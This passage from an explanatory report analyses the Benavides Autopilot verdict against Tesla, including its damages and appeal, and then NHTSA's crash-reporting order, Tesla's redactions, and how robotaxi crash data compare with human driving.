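| Missing feature | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which limits a system to mapped roads | Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had it |
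| A camera watching the driver | Sensing hands on the wheel did not keep McGee attentive | Only four cars had one, and McGee was holding the wheel |
| Warnings or braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no warning | No car in 2019 could do this, and false alarms would cause other crashes |

Tesla is most convincing on braking. It challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and says they never tried to name one. Their own expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. Tesla also explained that the car could detect the Tahoe without reacting because the detection came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not control the brakes.

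Tesla's argument about geofencing is weaker. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could still use it on Card Sound Road. Cadillac had shown with its CT6 that a carmaker could enforce such a limit. Tesla replied that the CT6 was a different kind of product because it allowed hands-free driving and relied on maps. Those differences explain why Cadillac needed geofencing more, but not why Tesla could not have used it. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the court held that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs under either test.

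Tesla's evidence about McGee's hands can also support the plaintiffs. The car detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was reaching around on the floor for his phone. This suggests that detecting a driver's hands on the wheel does not ensure that the driver is paying attention. NHTSA identified the same weakness, but only five years after the crash, and Florida law requires the car to be judged by what was known and possible when Tesla built it.

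### Was McGee the only cause?

The maker of a defective car is liable only if the defect helped cause the injury. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause because he was speeding, was not looking, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla wrote that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

Pressing the accelerator made the crash worse. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 62 mph the Tesla carried (62/45)² ≈ 1.9 times as much as it would have at Autopilot's 45 mph limit. Pressing the pedal also stopped the cruise control from braking, and the car was designed to display an alert about this after six seconds. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the pedal also switched off automatic emergency braking.

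But the pedal does not explain why McGee felt able to search the floor. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, blamed complacency, saying he thought the car would make up for his lapse. Moore thought a week's suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in force that day, because McGee might have struck out less often under a stricter rule. Fewer strikeouts would have meant the rule was working, but they would not prove that he would have left his phone on the floor.

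Judge Bloom let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She reasoned that without Autopilot, McGee would have had to keep his hands on the wheel more or risk drifting out of his lane. But Moore accepted that McGee could have crashed anyway, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that the design probably contributed to the crash, but they did not have to rule out that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot.

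### Warnings and marketing

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The car displayed a reminder to hold the wheel each time Autosteer came on, and the manual contained several pages of warnings. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and that McGee had not read the warnings it gave. Looking away at 62 mph is obviously dangerous, but it is less obvious that a car able to steer itself and detect a parked SUV will drive into it, and McGee had not expected that. A clearer manual would not have helped him, however, because he never opened it.

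To show what drivers were led to believe, the plaintiffs cited a Tesla video captioned "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and Elon Musk's prediction, two days before the crash, that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen either, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He remembered watching a video of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel.

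The marketing is therefore weak evidence of why McGee looked down. It is more relevant to the consumer-expectations test, which concerns ordinary buyers, but the evidence on that question was also thin. Cummings had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, only 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, though that share of a large fleet would be a lot of drivers.

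### The crash data

The jury also heard a dispute over video and data from McGee's car that Tesla had not handed over. The plaintiffs, who obtained the material and used it to reconstruct the last moments before impact, accused Tesla of hiding or losing it. Tesla said it had made an unintentional mistake. It asked for a new trial partly because the jury had heard about the issue, which it called a "sideshow", and noted that Judge Bloom had rejected the claim of bad faith before the trial.

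Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data. The sanctions came after the verdict, so they cannot have influenced the jury. Tesla's objection still has some merit, because how a company handles evidence after a crash does not affect whether its car was defective beforehand. But the data was relevant to that question, because it supported the plaintiffs' claim, which Fortune (2025) reported before the trial, that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe without warning McGee.

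### Dividing $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides' parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, and Angulo's at $70 million. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility by percentage and the defendant pays only its own share:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
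|---|---|---|
| Benavides' parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| **Compensation** | **$129 million** | **$42.6 million** |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.6 million** |

The jury split the compensation for the victims' losses between McGee and Tesla, but it imposed punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct, on Tesla alone. As a result, Tesla owed nearly three times the value of McGee's share, even though it was held half as responsible. McGee's 67 percent came to about $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial.

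Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a "major vindication" of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. Blaming the driver did reduce what Tesla owed, since the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee and spared Tesla $86 million in compensation, but it failed as a complete defence. It may have mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, whereas Hsu had chosen to use Autopilot.

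### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia (case No. 26-10858).

Business groups supported Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the verdict would work as an "innovation tax". The Chamber reasoned that nobody claims an ordinary 2019 car needed geofencing or a camera watching the driver, so Tesla could have avoided these claims by offering no driver assistance at all. It expected other companies to conclude that leaving out driver assistance would protect them from similar claims.

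The weakness of this argument is that Autopilot can also make drivers complacent, and requiring safeguards against complacency is not the same as penalising a company for improving a car. The Chamber's argument about hindsight is stronger, because features that were rare in 2019 were familiar by the time of the trial, and jurors may find it hard to ignore that.

Tesla seems more likely to succeed on the punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the necessary recklessness to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash, which happened less than two months before McGee's, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts applying Florida law normally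 follow such rulings. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, also argued that punitive damages make no sense where a third party was mostly to blame. This argument is less persuasive, because McGee's recklessness does not show whether Tesla was reckless too. The plaintiffs can point to the 23 strikeouts, which Tesla recorded but did little about.

There is also a dispute about arithmetic. Florida caps punitive damages in most cases at three times compensation, but three times which figure? Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla and the Chamber say the base should be Tesla's share. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under the judge's reading it could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the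 US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in a case like this. If the court left the compensation alone, the possible results would be:

| Ruling on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
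| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

The two sides also disagree about their pretrial agreement to limit punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla read the limit as a multiple of its own share of the compensation, while the plaintiffs read it as a multiple of all the compensation.

In their own brief, quoted by Electrek, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the company's share. The plaintiffs have argued that the design was dangerous regardless of what McGee did. Their lawyer Adam Boumel told Insurance Journal that Tesla put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

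### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has continued to settle lawsuits, including one in September 2026 over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who was killed in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph on a California freeway. His family claimed that Tesla's marketing had led him to trust the system too much. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had let the fraud claims proceed because the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". At that stage the judge had to decide only whether the claims were plausible, and because Tesla settled, no jury will rule on them.

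Tesla also settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using FSD (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash had led to a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). A trial might have shown how jurors treat a system that does more of the driving than Autopilot. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no verdict against Tesla over either system since *Benavides*.

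### What experiments predict about juries

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2019) asked participants about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver in control and another who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient about faulty systems, and suggested that federal law might have to set the standard instead.

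Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. Across two studies, participants took the difficulty of the situation into account but blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. The two findings are compatible because these studies compared a car driving itself with a person driving alone, so in neither case could blame be split between a driver and a system.

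Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) studied supervised automation in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash but still blamed the driver most.

The Miami jury's 67/33 split looks consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame a machine less than a human who makes the same mistake, but it cannot confirm that finding. A test would have required a second jury to judge an identical crash in which a human co-driver had failed to warn McGee. Without that comparison, Tesla's 33 percent share could be lenient, harsh or about right. The verdict does not refute Franklin and colleagues either, because McGee's car was not driving itself. It also does not test Beckers and colleagues' result, because McGee had about 11 seconds in which he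 could have seen the junction and stopped.

The jurors also had a different task from the participants in these experiments. They heard weeks of evidence about a real company, including its chief executive's promises and its handling of data, and had to apply Florida law. They divided responsibility between McGee and Tesla rather than between a driver and a machine, and then decided on a punishment, which the experiments did not ask about. Tesla's settlements also make later verdicts harder to learn from, because the cases that reach a jury are not a representative sample.

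## The crash reporting order and the dispute over what the data show

Before 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to learn that a crash involved automation. Carmakers filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only when someone alleged a defect. Roach (2026) explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* that those reports did not identify cars with driver assistance or automated driving systems.

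NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 to fill that gap. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the order listed 106 companies. It requires only these companies, not drivers, to report crashes. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

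### The 30-second window

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order counts a system as "engaged" even if the driver only tried to switch it on and the car rejected the attempt.

The window matters because a system can hand back control just before impact, as Autopilot did in the emergency-scene crashes that NHTSA analysed in 2022. A rule that counted only systems active at the moment of impact could have missed many of those crashes and made the driver look solely responsible. The finding does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to escape blame. NHTSA also found that collision warnings had sounded in most of these crashes and that automatic emergency braking had intervened in about half, so the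 cars often reacted to the obstacle, but very late.

At 70 mph a car travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so the order also covers crashes in which the driver took over more than half a mile earlier and then made their own mistake. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the 30-second window as an allowance for handovers and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether the system is on. The broad definition helps the agency find crashes to investigate, but it also means that a report of an "engaged" system is weak evidence of what caused the crash.

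### What the 2025 amendment changed

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It relaxed several requirements:

| Result of the crash | Deadline before | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving system (ADS) | 5 days | 5 days |
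| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, ADS | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. The exceptions in the last row cover minor collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form.

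NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for practical reasons. The deadline required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Roach adds that most companies contacted NHTSA directly about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway.

Consumer Reports, an advocacy and product-testing organisation, had urged the government to keep the order after Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams wanted to abolish it. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it objected to the removal of Level 2 tow-away crashes from the data. A crash in which a driver-assist car slides into a barrier without firing an airbag or sending anyone to hospital is now left out, although loss of grip was one of the main patterns in NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes.

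The organisation's larger complaint was that the amendment did nothing about underreporting. A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, and it doesn't have to look for others. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later from NTSB investigators. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not set up that collection to transmit crash information.

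NHTSA responded that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. This definition stops a company from ignoring a crash it has heard about, but gives it no reason to find out about more crashes.

The order, issued in April 2025, is in force for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged after receiving 14 comments, one of which asked it to drop Level 2 systems. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that a proposal was due in November 2025, but NHTSA does not appear to have published one by December 2026.

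### Why a count is not a crash rate

Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. This does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other makers', because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Electrek also believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's customers.

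Tesla also learns about more of its crashes because its cars can report serious ones over the mobile network, while most rivals rely on customers' claims. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes for this reason alone.

Suppose, for example, that two companies sell equally safe systems, their customers drive the same distance, and each has 500 reportable crashes. If the first company learns of 90 percent of its crashes and the second learns of 16 percent, they will file 450 and 80 reports. The first will account for 85 percent of the reports, even though the systems are equally safe. The example does not show that Tesla's systems are as safe as its rivals', because nobody outside the companies knows the real detection rates.

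NHTSA has declined to collect mileage under the order. It describes the programme as an early warning for defects, not a scorecard, and says it can request mileage when it investigates. That limit is reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to look at, but it leaves the public with no official way to calculate rates from the large set of crashes reported.

Tesla publishes rates of its own, but these typically count only crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Suppose that a group of drivers has one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Counting only the crashes that deploy airbags gives

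500,000 / 0.18 ≈ 2.8 million miles between crashes.

Counting only airbag crashes makes the distance between crashes look about 5.6 times longer (1 / 0.18), although the drivers are no safer. Tesla's measure also includes crashes that set off the other devices, so the exaggeration is probably somewhat smaller. Airbag crashes are reasonable to count because they are serious and easy for a car to record, but the comparison is misleading when one side counts only those and the other counts every crash reported to the police.

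Even with a matching threshold, other differences would remain. Tesla intended Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, where drivers generally crash less per mile than in towns. Tesla's telemetry also misses some severe crashes, because a car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report one. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that the telemetry had missed.

### Tesla's redactions

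The order lets a company claim three parts of a report as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Electrek found that Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

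Tesla says it would "suffer financial harm" if the information were published. It has argued that competitors could use it to judge its progress with autonomous systems, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. This argument is most plausible for the software version, since a rival could track how each release performs. It is harder to accept for a description of a collision on a public road, which other large carmakers publish about their own cars. Consumer Reports similarly accepts that trade secrets may need protection, but says crash details rarely do.

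NHTSA says federal law forbids it to release information that a company has properly claimed as confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim. The agency receives the full reports, but researchers and injured people see only the redacted versions and may have to sue to get the data, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of its crash reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October 2026, Electrek described Tesla as still under investigation over its reporting, and NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome since.

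### Ordinary accidents in Tesla's reports

Tesla's reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. In 2026 Electrek began using these details to find deaths that the police and local press had treated as ordinary accidents. Its staff convert the reported time to local time and compare it with the time the police gave. They also check that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome match, and that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October they had matched nine crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

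One of the nine crashes killed Steven Alvarez, 23, in Clute, Texas, on 20 May 2026. His Model 3 left a street, went through a park fence and hit the buildings around a disused swimming pool. Police thought he had probably suffered a medical episode, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. According to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, Tesla told NHTSA that a Level 2 system was "verified engaged" and that the car was travelling at 104 mph.

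Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla's secrecy but is careful about this case. Neither Autopilot nor FSD would normally drive at 104 mph on a residential street, so Alvarez may have pressed the accelerator, perhaps involuntarily during a medical emergency. The speed could also be wrong. Even "verified engaged" does not establish that the system was still steering when the car left the road, because of the 30-second window, in which a car at 104 mph travels nearly nine-tenths of a mile.

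Another match gives more reason to suspect the software. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry ran into the back of a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4, killing a 43-year-old man in the car. Troopers could not explain why the car had stopped, and Tesla reported that a driver-assist system was engaged and the car's speed was 0 mph. The software may have stopped the car either for no good reason or because the driver was no longer responding. Tesla has withheld its account of the crash, which might settle the question.

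The matches show that police and reporters can miss the involvement of driver assistance in a fatal crash, which makes it easier to blame the driver by default. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Electrek searches only for deaths that made the news and can be matched to a single report.

### The driver in Katy

Drivers can also blame the system after overriding it. After the June 2026 crash into a house in Katy, Texas, the driver told police that driver assistance was on.

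That was true but left out the most important fact: according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The street ended at a junction, but the car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The finding comes from data recovered from the car, which are much stronger evidence than the driver's recollection.

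The NTSB's report is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. It has not explained why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver may have done so deliberately, had a medical problem or mistaken the pedal for the brake. There may also be a design question about whether a car should accept full throttle towards a dead end. But on the present evidence, FSD did not choose the speed, and the case against the driver is stronger than it was against George McGee, who pressed his accelerator while expecting the car to brake for obstacles.

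Under the order, the Katy and Clute crashes both count as fatal crashes with a Level 2 system engaged. The public knows much more about Katy because Tesla and the NTSB released details from the car. Electrek complains that Tesla discloses details only when they favour it. Tesla's disclosure about Katy was accurate as far as investigators have established, but it weakens the company's argument that describing a crash would harm its business.

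### Cars without a human driver

A robotaxi's passengers have no duty to supervise it, so nobody can blame them for looking at a phone. In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from its accounts of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. In all 17 crashes, the automated driving system was engaged and an employee was on board as a safety monitor, so the accounts do not cover cars operating with nobody watching.

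Tesla wrote the accounts itself. Sorted by what happened, they fall into four groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| A dog or a reversing car made contact with the moving Tesla | 2 |
| The Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle while driving itself | 6 |
| The Tesla hit an object while a remote operator was driving | 2 |

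Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system. The accounts support that only narrowly, because in eight of the 17 crashes the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a metal chain, an electrical pole or a trailer hitch. In one of the eight, a punctured tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over. The software may also be at fault when a car is hit from behind, because other drivers find it harder to anticipate a car that hesitates or stops unexpectedly. Uber's test cars had the same pattern of rear-end collisions before the Tempe crash.

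In the two crashes under remote control, a human operator could be to blame. Both times, the safety monitor asked for help and the operator took over. One operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, and the other drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed four more crash reports by July, including one classed as a remote-operator collision. A remote operator can make mistakes like any driver, but Tesla decides when the operator takes over and what they can see of the road.

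Tesla's 17 accounts do not show a crash rate because they omit mileage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage. In its published analyses, Waymo reports that its cars have been in roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

The result depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo's published method uses human crash records from the areas where its cars operate, which is much fairer than using a national average. It also raises the human figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA has estimated at about 32 percent of the total. This adjustment is sensible because Waymo's cars record nearly all their crashes. If the 80 percent figure includes the adjustment, removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage to about 71 percent (1 − 0.20 / 0.68), which is still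 large.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or exhausted and those in old cars without automatic braking. That is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis might prevent by replacing ordinary traffic. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat, and closer to what a court might expect of a careful driver.

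Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has long cautioned that robotaxi companies have driven too few miles to compare their death rates with those of human drivers. American drivers have recently averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles of driving, for example, would result in about three deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would, by chance, have one death or none over that distance about one time in six. Injury crashes are far more common, so Waymo's evidence on them is much stronger.
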